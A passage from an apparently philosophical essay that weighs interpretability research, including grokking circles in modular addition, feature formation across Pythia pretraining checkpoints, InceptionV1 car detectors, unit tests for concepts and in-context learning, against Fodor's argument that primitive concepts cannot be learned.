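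So a latent with a convincing label is poor evidence that training created a feature, or even that the model uses one. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and other comparisons have been more favorable to the method. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, for example, found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. A claim about learning needs a comparison with the same network before training, on a measure that can distinguish the word "trainers" from the people it refers to. By that standard, the economic-development latent is a reasonable candidate for something training added, since nothing in the input code groups "Development" with "Authority".

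## Features that appear during training

The latent for economic development may be something that training added, but comparing trained models with random ones doesn't show when it formed or whether the model uses it. A full case for a new feature would have to meet three conditions:

1. The untrained network does not have the feature, or has it no more strongly than it has any arbitrary pattern by chance.
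2. The feature forms during an identifiable period of training.
3. Removing or altering the feature changes the network's behaviour in the way its supposed content predicts.

If a unit detects vowels, removing it should make the network predict letters as if it could no longer distinguish vowels from consonants. If the network only gets slightly worse at everything, the unit matters, but there is little reason to say that it detects vowels.

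### Addition on a circle

The most closely studied case is a network that does a simple kind of arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and giving the remainder. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own input and output units, so the encoding doesn't indicate that 7 is next to 8.

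The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on them then rose quickly to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to illustrate how researchers can study how a network learns a method, as well as the method itself.

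By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. The idea is easier to follow modulo 7, as with the days of the week. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that each step is a seventh of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, so it needs the identities

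cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

where w is the size of one step. Take 3 + 6, which is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for the number 3, and 0.623 and −0.782 for the number 6. The identities give

cosine: (−0.901 × 0.623) − (0.434 × −0.782) = −0.22

sine: (0.434 × 0.623) + (−0.901 × −0.782) = 0.97,

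which are the cosine and sine for the number 2. The output weights then give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer, 2, scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

With 113 numbers on the circle, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network gets round this by using several circles with different step sizes. In the main experiment it used five, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hundred-and-thirteenths of a turn. A wrong answer may score well on one circle but does not score well on all of them, as three of the five show:

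| Answer is off by | Step 14 | Step 35 | Step 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

### Whether the network uses the circles

A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. The sum describes the output well, but it could do so without reflecting how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues also tested it by removing parts of the computation.

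The researchers measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that gave equal probability to all 113 answers would have an error of 4.73, and the trained network's error was about 0.0000002. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores raised the error substantially, while removing everything except the circles lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest was apparently noise. Ten directions in the hidden layer carry the cosine and sine of the sum on each circle. Removing these raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

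The identities also imply that the network needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a simpler network with ReLU units to add modulo 23, then changed the function the units applied after training. When the units squared their input, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, because the square of a sum of two waves contains the product of the waves. When the units passed on their input unchanged, which produces no products, accuracy fell to 4 per cent, about the level of guessing.

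These tests are fairly specific, but a more specific one could remove a single circle from the network. The network should then confuse exactly the answers that the remaining circles separate least.

It is less certain what the network computes from the circles. Later researchers found that some networks trained on the same task average the two points on the circle (the "pizza" method) instead of adding their angles (the "clock" method). A single network can use both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a more abstract method. Each hidden unit responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network finds the answer where these sets overlap. All these accounts include the circles as a feature of the network, but they differ on how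 the network uses them.

### When the circles formed

After finding the five circles, Nanda and colleagues looked for them in earlier versions of the network. They calculated the error using only the five circles, to measure how well the new method worked by itself. They also calculated the error on the training pairs without the five circles, to measure how well the network could still do by memorising.

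| Passes through the data | Error on training pairs | Error on other pairs | Error with only the circles | Training error without the circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period the network's results hardly changed, but it came to depend on the circles even for pairs it had already memorised. The circles therefore formed gradually over about 8,000 passes. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with the new method.

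The researchers attribute both changes to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circles fit the data with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump.

He and colleagues describe a less sharp division between memorising and generalising. In their networks, waves of all frequencies were already growing inside each hidden unit during memorisation, and together they formed a distorted version of the final solution. Weight decay later removed all but the strongest wave in each unit.

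Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured the hidden layer more directly. In networks adding modulo 31, they calculated the share of variation in hidden activity that depends only on the sum of the two inputs, which would be about 3 per cent if the activity were random. During a stretch of training when the training error varied by less than 8 per cent, this share rose from about 2 to 12 per cent, and accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

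Fresh output weights, fitted to the hidden layer at each stage of training using only the training pairs, reached 90 per cent accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. A feature can evidently be good enough to solve a task long before the network makes full use of it.

### Traces in the random weights

A nativist will ask whether the circles were in the network before training, and in one sense they were. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a perfect circle can be found in random weights if the network represents each number by a long enough list of values. To find the circle, a classifier needs two directions, one that gives the right cosine for every number and one that gives the right sine. With 113 numbers, each direction has to satisfy 113 equations. The network in the main experiment used lists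 of 128 values, so each direction has 128 adjustable weights, and there is always a solution.

But the same classifier could find the numbers arranged around the circle in any order, including the alphabetical order of their English names. Similarly, a classifier can recover any group of letters from random hidden units. The circles did not stand out from arbitrary patterns like these.

Random lists can still be useful. Ding and colleagues fixed the lists at their random values and trained only the later layers. Networks adding modulo 59 did much better on new pairs if each list had more than 59 values. With lists that long, the later layers could solve the task without new circles forming in the lists, as in lazy training.

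Without a classifier, each circle is only weakly present in the random weights. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 frequencies, so random weights contain some of each frequency. On average, each frequency makes up 2/113, or 1.8 per cent, of the total. In the trained network, only six of the 56 frequencies have appreciable strength in the lists.

The traces do affect which circles survive training. Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived almost every time. In a simplified setting, He and colleagues proved that the wave that comes to dominate a single hidden unit tends to be the one that starts out largest and whose input and output weights are best aligned.

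The nativist is right that training selects among frequencies already present in the random weights. But those weights contain every frequency simply because they are numbers, and they would contain the same traces if the task were different. A frequency can also start out very weak and still grow during training. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues reduced all but two frequencies to about a millionth, and training still sometimes revived one of the others.

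*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why training amplifies waves by deriving them from the statistics of the training pairs. It observes that a method's ability to solve the task doesn't explain why gradient descent finds it. Such a derivation would not settle whether the resulting feature is primitive.

### Following features through pretraining

Language models are harder to study because nobody knows in advance which features to look for. Most of the research uses the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints, or saved versions, from throughout pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining lasted 143,000 steps, and the checkpoints include the untrained model.

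*Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output weights of a small, fully trained Pythia model and applied it to previous checkpoints. The autoencoder failed on the early ones, but this doesn't prove that the features were missing, because the model may have had them in different directions.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on many checkpoints at once. It approximates the activity at checkpoint t as

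z₁d₁(t) + z₂d₂(t) + … + zₘdₘ(t).

The strengths z are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own directions d. If a feature does not help reproduce the activity at some checkpoint, the training penalty shrinks its direction there to almost nothing. The length of d(t) therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint t. Separate classifiers, trained as a check for each feature at each checkpoint, generally made fewer errors where the direction was longer.

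They applied this to 32 checkpoints of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present before training, when the weights were still random, then dropped and recovered around step 128 and slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

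Simple features tended to form first. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence and help the model continue it mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, another language model rated those that peaked later as somewhat more complex on average (a correlation of 0.31).

Most of the new features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. That is nearly as long as possible, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. Their directions were less stable. The directions before step 1,000 were almost at right angles to those after it, and they turned more slowly from then on.

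### How much depends on the tool

A crosscoder could make a feature's gradual start look sudden, because the penalty that shrinks unused directions also shrinks weakly used ones. Ge and colleagues did find that some features formed abruptly and others slowly. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size for features that represent categories of meaning.

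The opposite method is to train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, counting two features as the same if they were active on similar tokens. They found far more turnover. In the smaller model, only 43 per cent of the quarter of features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of the least varied quarter.

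Some of that turnover probably comes from the autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts. Only about 20 per cent of one autoencoder's features had a close match in another, even after 200 million training examples, and the share was lower with less training. Stecher and colleagues used a looser standard for a match, but they trained each autoencoder for only 4,000 steps. A feature that seems to disappear between two checkpoints may be one that the second autoencoder didn't find.

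In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing the concepts in advance. They trained classifiers for 12 properties of words, such as part of speech, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. To correct for memorisation of words, they trained a second classifier on random labels, giving every occurrence of a word the same label, and subtracted its score from the first's.

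They also measured whether training was acting on each concept. At each checkpoint, they calculated how sensitive the prediction error was to small changes in the model's activity, and how much of this sensitivity lay in the directions the classifier used. If a concept takes up 10 of 1,000 directions, these should account for 1 per cent of the sensitivity by chance. If they account for 4 per cent, the concept's score is log₂(4/1) = 2. If the directions for the random labels account for 2 per cent, their score is 1. The researchers call the difference between the two scores, here 1, Concept Energy.

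Concept Energy was close to zero for most concepts during the first 32 steps. From step 64 onwards, about 90 per cent of the measurements in the larger model were positive. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the classifier's score for 11 of the 12 concepts in one model and 9 in the other. This makes it less likely that the concepts are artefacts of the classifiers, because the prediction error depends on the model, not the classifier. But some concepts had several peaks, so it isn't obvious which peak should count as the concept's appearance.

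### The link to behaviour

Ge and colleagues tested whether the features they found affect the model's grammar. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers", not the nearer noun, "desk". They swapped singular and plural nouns in such sentences and estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for the right verb. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few tens of the top features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few tens largely preserved it.

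The researchers chose these features for their effect on the task, so it is unsurprising that removing them hurt performance. The better evidence is that the features' labels, which come from the passages that activate them, fit the task. For example, a feature for plural nouns is what a model needs to choose "are" over "is". It would help to know whether removing the features also changes unrelated predictions.

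A feature's influence can also decline while the feature survives. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. One feature, which responds to the ending "-ists", had 45 per cent of its effect on behaviour at the first checkpoint, 41 per cent at the second and 14 per cent at the last. As training continued, detectors for particular word fragments gave way to features for whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs.

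Other results suggest that a feature can have a sensible label without much affecting the model's predictions. Stecher and colleagues identified 51 long-lasting features in the smaller model, about a third of which were already weakly active before training. Removing all 51 raised the error by 0.90, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 40 per cent of its former probability. Almost all of this effect came from 19 features with no clear meaning, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text. Removing the 32 features with clear labels, such as those for words that open a sentence, made no measurable difference.

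Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, found a similar gap in seven language models. They split a layer's activity into components and found that reproducing the activity took 73 per cent of them, while preserving the model's predictions took only 6.6 per cent. Using only this smaller set lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, although it left about 96 per cent of the variation in the activity unexplained. Autoencoders and crosscoders are trained to reproduce activity, so many of the features they find may have little effect on what the model does.

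| Feature | Absent at the start | Period of formation | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Chance-level traces only | 1,400 to 9,400 passes | As predicted |
| Features for verb agreement (Ge and colleagues) | Probably, though the method could miss weak traces | From about step 1,000 | As predicted, but effect on other tasks unclear |
| Long-lasting features (Stecher and colleagues) | About a third weakly active | Mostly by step 1,000 | Large, but not for features with clear labels |
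| Twelve properties of words (Wang and colleagues) | Little pressure from training in the first 32 steps | Varies, sometimes with several peaks | Not tested by removal |

Only the circles clearly meet all three conditions, and they come from a one-layer network that does a single kind of sum. The features for verb agreement are the best candidates in a language model. To show by the same standard that these features are new, researchers would need a comparison with arbitrary groups of nouns in the untrained model, since a classifier could pick out plurals in that model by memorising the words one by one.

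## Whether learned features are primitive, and whether they are concepts

A nativist can accept that training produced the circles a network uses for addition and still not count them as evidence against Fodor. The circles may be compounds of things the network could already represent, or they may not be concepts at all. In either case, the network would not have learned a new primitive concept.

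### A car detector and its parts

The claim that learned features are compounds seems most plausible for networks that recognise objects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces the connections inside InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. One unit in a fairly late layer responds to cars. Its inputs include earlier-layer detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

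These parts are themselves built from simpler features, and all of them ultimately depend on pixels. Curve detectors in an early layer depend mainly on simpler detectors for lines and curves. The positive weights from a simpler curve detector are themselves arranged along a curve, so the later unit activates when short pieces of curve with the right orientation appear at each point along a longer one. Pieces with the opposite orientation suppress it. Olah and colleagues understood this well enough to set all the weights by hand and get a similar detector.

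This resembles a child building a concept of lifting out of CAUSE, GO and UP, except that the network had no wheel detector to build with before training. The wheel detector is in an earlier layer, but gradient descent adjusts all the layers together. The only parts available from the start were the pixels, and hardly anyone thinks that CAR has a definition in terms of pixels.

In a toy version, the car unit's activity depends on three part detectors, each with an activity of 0 or 1. The car unit adds up the three activities and subtracts 1.5, with negative totals counting as zero.

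| Image | Windows | Body | Wheels | Car unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Car in long grass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the transcript from the Cognitive Science Society, Fodor insists that a definition must state necessary and sufficient conditions, and that nothing could be a dog without being an animal. The three parts do not define CAR by that standard, because no single part is necessary and all three together don't guarantee a car, so they are closer to a prototype.

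### Parts as causes and parts as content

The nativist can answer that the toy unit does have a definition, "has at least two of the three parts", though this doesn't define CAR. Someone examining a network can write a formula like this for any unit, but nothing in the toy network represents "at least two of". The next layer gets only a number from the car unit, and a value of 0.5 could have come from windows and a body or from windows and wheels. By contrast, someone who defines BACHELOR as UNMARRIED MAN can use the parts of the definition to infer that a bachelor is unmarried.

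The formula also changes too easily to be the unit's content. Suppose training lowers the weight on the body detector from 1 to 0.4. Windows and a body now add up to 1.4, which is too little to activate the unit, but windows and wheels still activate it. If the formula were the content, this change would have replaced one concept with another, and that might happen many times during training even though whole cars activated the unit throughout.

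Stephen Laurence made a similar argument about people at the 2005 symposium. On his account, the concept DOG gets its content from its connection to dogs, and that connection can depend on different mechanisms in different people. One person may go by what dogs look like, while another may rely on experts. Frank Keil showed the audience pictures of a weasel and a ferret and said he no longer knew which was which. He still thought he had both concepts, because he knew what sort of expert to ask. If two people can share a concept while using different mechanisms, the mechanism is not part of the concept's content.

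InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that suppress each other, then combines them in units that respond to heads facing either way. These units also get more direct input from parts of heads, which bypasses both pathways. A nativist will naturally read the combined feature as LEFT-FACING OR RIGHT-FACING, which has the same form as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, but this reading leaves out some of what activates the units.

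The layer after the car unit is an even harder case for the nativist. The network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected another pure car detector. It makes more sense to say, as Shea does about the letters in NETtalk, that these units help produce the new representation without being part of what it means. If the pattern got its content from those units, it would be a car concept made of dog concepts.

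It isn't clear which parts a feature has. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a unit that responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. A sparse autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur, though the paper calls its results very early. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to connect such features across layers by removing one and finding which activity in the next layer changes most. This method can show only that one feature affects another.

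*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searches for combinations of labelled concepts that describe when a unit is active. A combination's score is the area where it overlaps with the unit's activity divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match would score 1. For one unit that responds to plants, "indoor greenhouse" scores 0.098, and adding other greenhouses and vegetable gardens raises this only to 0.130.

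Such low scores do not show that the units have no definitions, because the measure is too crude. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a unit that locates aeroplanes but has an overlap of only 9 per cent. In that study, a unit counts as active only at the 1 per cent of positions where it responds most, so it could not score above 10 per cent for anything that covered a tenth of the images. More interestingly, the network learned this unit while being trained only to classify scenes, with no labels for aeroplanes or other objects.

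The nativist can still reasonably ask why we should say that the car unit represents cars and not windows above wheels. WINDOWS ABOVE WHEELS is a compound, and a unit with that content would make no mistake in responding to a bus. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that people lack clear language for the difference between detecting an object and detecting a texture that usually accompanies it. They have much more evidence about curves, including drawn curves at many angles and rotated photographs. For cars, researchers would need pictures that show cars without windows above wheels, or the reverse, and also a theory of content to determine which responses are errors. The compound reading is more plausible for the curve detectors, since a long curve consists of short ones.

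If the parts are merely causes, Fodor can repeat his objection that learning one thing may give someone a concept she has not learned. At the symposium, he gave the example of people who study hydrodynamics and then find that they have the concept DOG. Laurence replied that information about how dogs look is relevant to dogs in a way that hydrodynamics is not. When Fodor pressed him to explain this relevance, Laurence offered to give up the word "learning", but maintained that such concepts were neither innate nor acquired as one might acquire something from a kick in the head. Windows and wheels are relevant to cars in the same way, so Laurence's description seems to fit the car detector too.

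### The BROWN COW test

Fodor's main reason for denying that statistical patterns are concepts was that they don't combine properly. He raised this with McClelland after a talk by Sourabh Niyogi, whose subjects had moved blocks on a screen. Some blocks lit up others on contact, and the subjects had to discover that there were four kinds of block, which they could not tell apart by appearance. McClelland liked that the process started with individual blocks and sorted them into clusters, which could then serve as concepts and be named.

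Fodor replied that the clusters would combine if they were definitions, but McClelland himself did not believe they were. If they are statistical, Fodor argued, they will not combine and so cannot be concepts.

Fodor's example was BROWN COW. Anyone who has BROWN and COW can think about brown cows, and BROWN COW applies to things that are both brown and cows because of what its parts apply to. Definitions would pass this test, because joining a definition of "brown" to a definition of "cow" gives a definition of "brown cow". Prototypes seem to fail it, as the example of the pet fish showed. Fodor's solution was to treat BROWN and COW as primitives that have no definitions but refer to brown things and to cows.

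Fodor applied the same test to skills. When the philosopher Andy Clark objected that Fodor's whole argument depended on separating concepts from the ability to do things, Fodor answered that skills don't compose, so they can't be concepts. His answer matters for networks because we naturally describe a detector as having a skill.

Laurence suggested avoiding the dilemma by letting a concept's role in thought fix what it refers to, so that the references could combine even if the roles did not. Fodor asked how a role could fix a reference and said he would like to see an example. But his own primitives also need something to connect them to the world, and he allowed that this could be almost anything. A statistical cluster could make that connection. The clusters themselves would then not need to combine, as long as the patterns of activity they produce do.

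Patterns of activity can combine by addition. Suppose one direction in a hidden layer stands for brown and another, at right angles to it, stands for cow. Later layers can recover both from their sum, even if no brown cow ever appeared in training.

Superposition makes this less reliable. If three features share two units, with directions 120 degrees apart, then any two that are present together will each seem only half present (1 − 0.5 = 0.5). In a large layer the directions can be much closer to right angles, which reduces the interference. But Olah and colleagues explain that a later layer can separate mixed car and dog features as long as cars and dogs do not occur together, whereas someone with the concepts DOG and CAR can think about a dog in a car.

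Addition also doesn't preserve which property belongs to which thing. A brown cow next to a white horse would activate the features for brown, white, cow and horse, and so would a white cow next to a brown horse. The network needs some way to represent which color goes with which animal, such as using different units for different parts of the picture.

Current language models can write sensibly about a purple cow in a submarine, so they evidently have some way of combining what they have learned about purple, cows and submarines. That does not show that a single feature for purple makes the same contribution in every phrase. Fodor would want to know how the model combines them, because he thought behaviour was only a symptom of having a concept.

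### Testing networks against Fodor's conditions

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of Fodor's conditions into experiments. The list they started from, in Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts*, requires that concepts be mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, be parts of thoughts and of one another, and be shareable between people, and that quite a lot of them be learned. Lovering and Pavlick left out the learning condition on the grounds that few people would deny that modern networks learn concepts, but Fodor's followers would deny this.

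Their images showed ovals, rectangles or polygons, with clean or fuzzy edges, in a horizontal, vertical or ring layout. These combinations give 18 classes, each with a made-up name. A "dax", for example, has clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout, so DAX is a compound by definition. The researchers used five networks to turn the images into patterns of activity. One had trained on ImageNet, two had trained on captioned images, and two started from random weights and trained on the 18 classes. Simple classifiers then used the activity to identify the class and detect each attribute.

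| Test | What counts as passing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The name depends on shape, layout and edges | About 98 per cent correct |
| Same type in new contexts | A detector for "vertical" also works for classes it did not train on | About 75 per cent in the hardest version, better with more varied training |
| Modularity | Removing one attribute leaves the others detectable | Largely passed |
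| Causation | Removing an attribute produces the expected naming errors | All five networks failed |

The grounding test used pairs of images that were identical apart from one attribute. In a harder version, colour almost always matched the class during training but was misleading afterwards. Networks already trained on other images were still right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

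The test of new contexts comes closest to BROWN COW. In its hardest version, researchers trained a detector for layout on three classes, all with clean ovals, and tried it on classes with other shapes and edges. Its accuracy was well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so the networks seem to represent "vertical" in much the same way whatever the shape. These combinations were new to the detector, but the two networks trained on this task had apparently seen all 18 classes, so the three with outside training are better evidence. None of the five networks was untrained, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to training.

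In the causal test, Lovering and Pavlick checked whether naming depends on the attributes. If it does, a network that has lost layout should still distinguish a dax from a "blick", which has a different shape, but should confuse a dax with a "slup", which differs only in layout. They removed the direction in the network's activity that best separated the layouts. The layout detectors then failed, as expected, but the classifier that named the classes could still distinguish layouts far better than chance. Removing more directions damaged all the attributes together.

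This could happen if a network stored layout twice, because removing the copy that the detector uses would leave the other available for naming. Lovering and Pavlick suggest another possibility, that a network represents the parts and also has a separate symbol for the whole, which it uses for naming. DAX would then be a compound by the experimenters' definition but work as a primitive inside the network.

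They looked for the missing connection by comparing the layers at which attributes and classes became detectable. Attributes became detectable first, and the overall rate of naming errors was close to what one would expect if the network worked out the class from the attributes. On individual images, however, attribute errors and naming errors mostly failed to match until the last layer. This mismatch is inconclusive, because both classifiers may be guessing if a layer does not yet separate ovals from rectangles.

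The removal method may also be at fault, because it assumes that an attribute is encoded linearly in the network's activity. Lovering and Pavlick say that they can't tell whether the representations or the tool failed, and that newer tools might give a different result. They also tested the easiest kind of compound, in which order doesn't matter, so passing every test would not show that a network could distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

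### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, thinks that networks develop functional concept proxies, which fall short of concepts. A proxy has the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. Boge requires only that concepts be fairly stable, open to revision and able to combine with others. One of his examples is Alex, a parrot who could say in what respect two objects were the same or different. On the account Boge cites, having a concept of one colour requires a concept of another, plus concepts of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, that can combine with the colours.

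The networks that Lovering and Pavlick tested come close to this, since they represent contrasting shapes that combine with contrasting layouts. Boge's doubts concern other networks, such as one that David Bau and colleagues trained to generate pictures. When the researchers switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures, so those units had the expected causal role. But other units put greyish-violet smudges into pictures of bedrooms, and switching those units off improved the pictures. Boge argues that if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it. He thinks it has learned only which patterns of pixels go together.

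This seems too quick. The smudges may be faults in how the network draws, and a person who draws beds badly can still have the concept BED. Failing at a task doesn't by itself show that a concept is missing, as Keil's weasel and ferret illustrate. Lovering and Pavlick make the same point about mistaking a cat for a skunk. A better test would be whether the network could connect beds to new information, which Boge also thinks a concept should allow. He doubts that training towards one fixed goal gives networks this flexibility, but expects the case for concepts to improve as models combine several kinds of input. Many current models combine text, images and sound, so his caution applies more clearly to the picture generator than to them.

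Even if Boge is right, the proxies still need explaining. He distinguishes them from a variable for social status that a statistician puts into a model by hand, because networks develop their proxies themselves. A feature could also be a representation without being a concept. Shea calls a representation non-conceptual if it can be correct or incorrect but has no constituent parts. For example, an animal might have a state that means there is a snake on the ground, even though no part of the state stands for snakes or for the ground.

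Shea points out that Fodor's case for nativism applies equally to representations of this kind, although they have no parts that could combine with others. So a nativist who says that the vowel detector represents vowels but isn't a concept still has to explain where the detector came from.

The nativist could restrict the argument to concepts. At the end of the symposium, Fodor told Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, that a hypothesis must have logical form, and complained that connectionists ignore this because they have no notion of constituents. On that view, a representation without constituents can't be a hypothesis, so the argument about testing hypotheses doesn't cover it. But the nativist would then be conceding that experience can produce new representations without any hypotheses, and would need a reason why concepts can't arise in the same way. The fact that concepts combine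 isn't such a reason, because BROWN and COW would combine just as well however someone had acquired them.

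## Learning a new concept from the prompt with fixed weights

All the networks discussed so far acquired their features through changes to their weights. A language model can also pick up something new from its prompt, the text it has to continue, while its weights stay fixed. Suppose someone gives a trained model a written version of the "flurg" experiment. The prompt lists a green circle as flurg, a red circle as not flurg and a green square as flurg, and ends with a question about a green triangle. A good model will probably answer that it is flurg. Nobody trained the model on this word, so its answer depends on the examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

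Learning from the prompt is the kind of network learning closest to Fodor's picture. When training changes the weights, one can reply to Fodor that the representing system itself has changed. That reply isn't available here, because the weights already determined how the model would respond to this prompt. Imagine a fixed program that divides each output in its prompt by the matching input, averages the results, and multiplies any new input by that average. After the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 it doubles numbers, and after 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 it triples them. The examples seem only to determine which of its existing abilities it uses.

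### How a model uses the examples

One mechanism is the induction head, which completes patterns by copying tokens. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) mention work on induction heads by Catherine Olsson and others in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In the simplest version, an attention head in an early layer records, for each word, the word before it. Suppose "car" follows "apple" in the prompt, and the model later reads "apple" again. A head in a later layer finds the word whose record is "apple" and copies it, so the model predicts "car".

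Exact copying can't label a green triangle, because the prompt contains no earlier one. But a head could compare descriptions by their parts. The triangle shares its colour with two of the earlier cards and its shape with none. If each green card gets an attention score of 2 and the red card gets 0, the two green cards supply 94 per cent of the information about the label, and both are flurg. Such a model would need a feature for green, as Fodor would expect, but not a hypothesis about what "flurg" means.

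Models can also condense the examples into a single vector, a list of numbers that describes a pattern of activity. Two groups, one led by Roee Hendel and the other by Eric Todd, computed such vectors from the examples in a prompt (cited in Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *ICLR*). Adding the vector to the model's activity on a new input can make the model perform the task. If the examples paired words with their opposites, adding the vector while the model processes "hot" should make "cold" more likely. This looks more like adopting a hypothesis, since one internal state represents the whole task, but the result doesn't show whether the task was new to the model.

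A third proposal is that a model carries out something like gradient descent on the examples within its activity. For example, a network might have one weight, w, which starts at 0, and be trained on the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 sets w to 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the network predicts 6 for a new input of 3. A simplified attention head can get the same answer without changing any weight. It multiplies each earlier output by its own input and by the new input, which gives 6 and 24, then adds these and multiplies the total by 0.2. Researchers have worked out weights that would make a transformer do this for linear problems, but Raventós and colleagues think more experiments are needed to show that trained transformers do the same. If they do, in-context learning need not test hypotheses any more than ordinary training does.

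### Choosing among familiar tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give an account much closer to Fodor's. To predict text well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. In a short biography, for example, a nationality often follows the name. When a prompt consists of examples, the model can use the same ability to work out which task they have in common. In a simplified form, the account is

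p(output | prompt) = Σ over tasks of p(output | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt).

The model makes the prediction that each task implies, weighted by how probable the task is given the prompt.

Suppose a model can do only two tasks that could fit the "flurg" prompt: picking out green things and picking out circles. Before any examples, it gives the circle task a probability of 0.75 and the green task 0.25. To allow for mistakes, it gives each label a probability of 0.9 of following the correct task.

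| Examples so far | Probability that "flurg" means green | Probability that a green triangle is flurg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Green circle is flurg | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Red circle is not flurg | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Green square is flurg | 0.96 | 0.87 |

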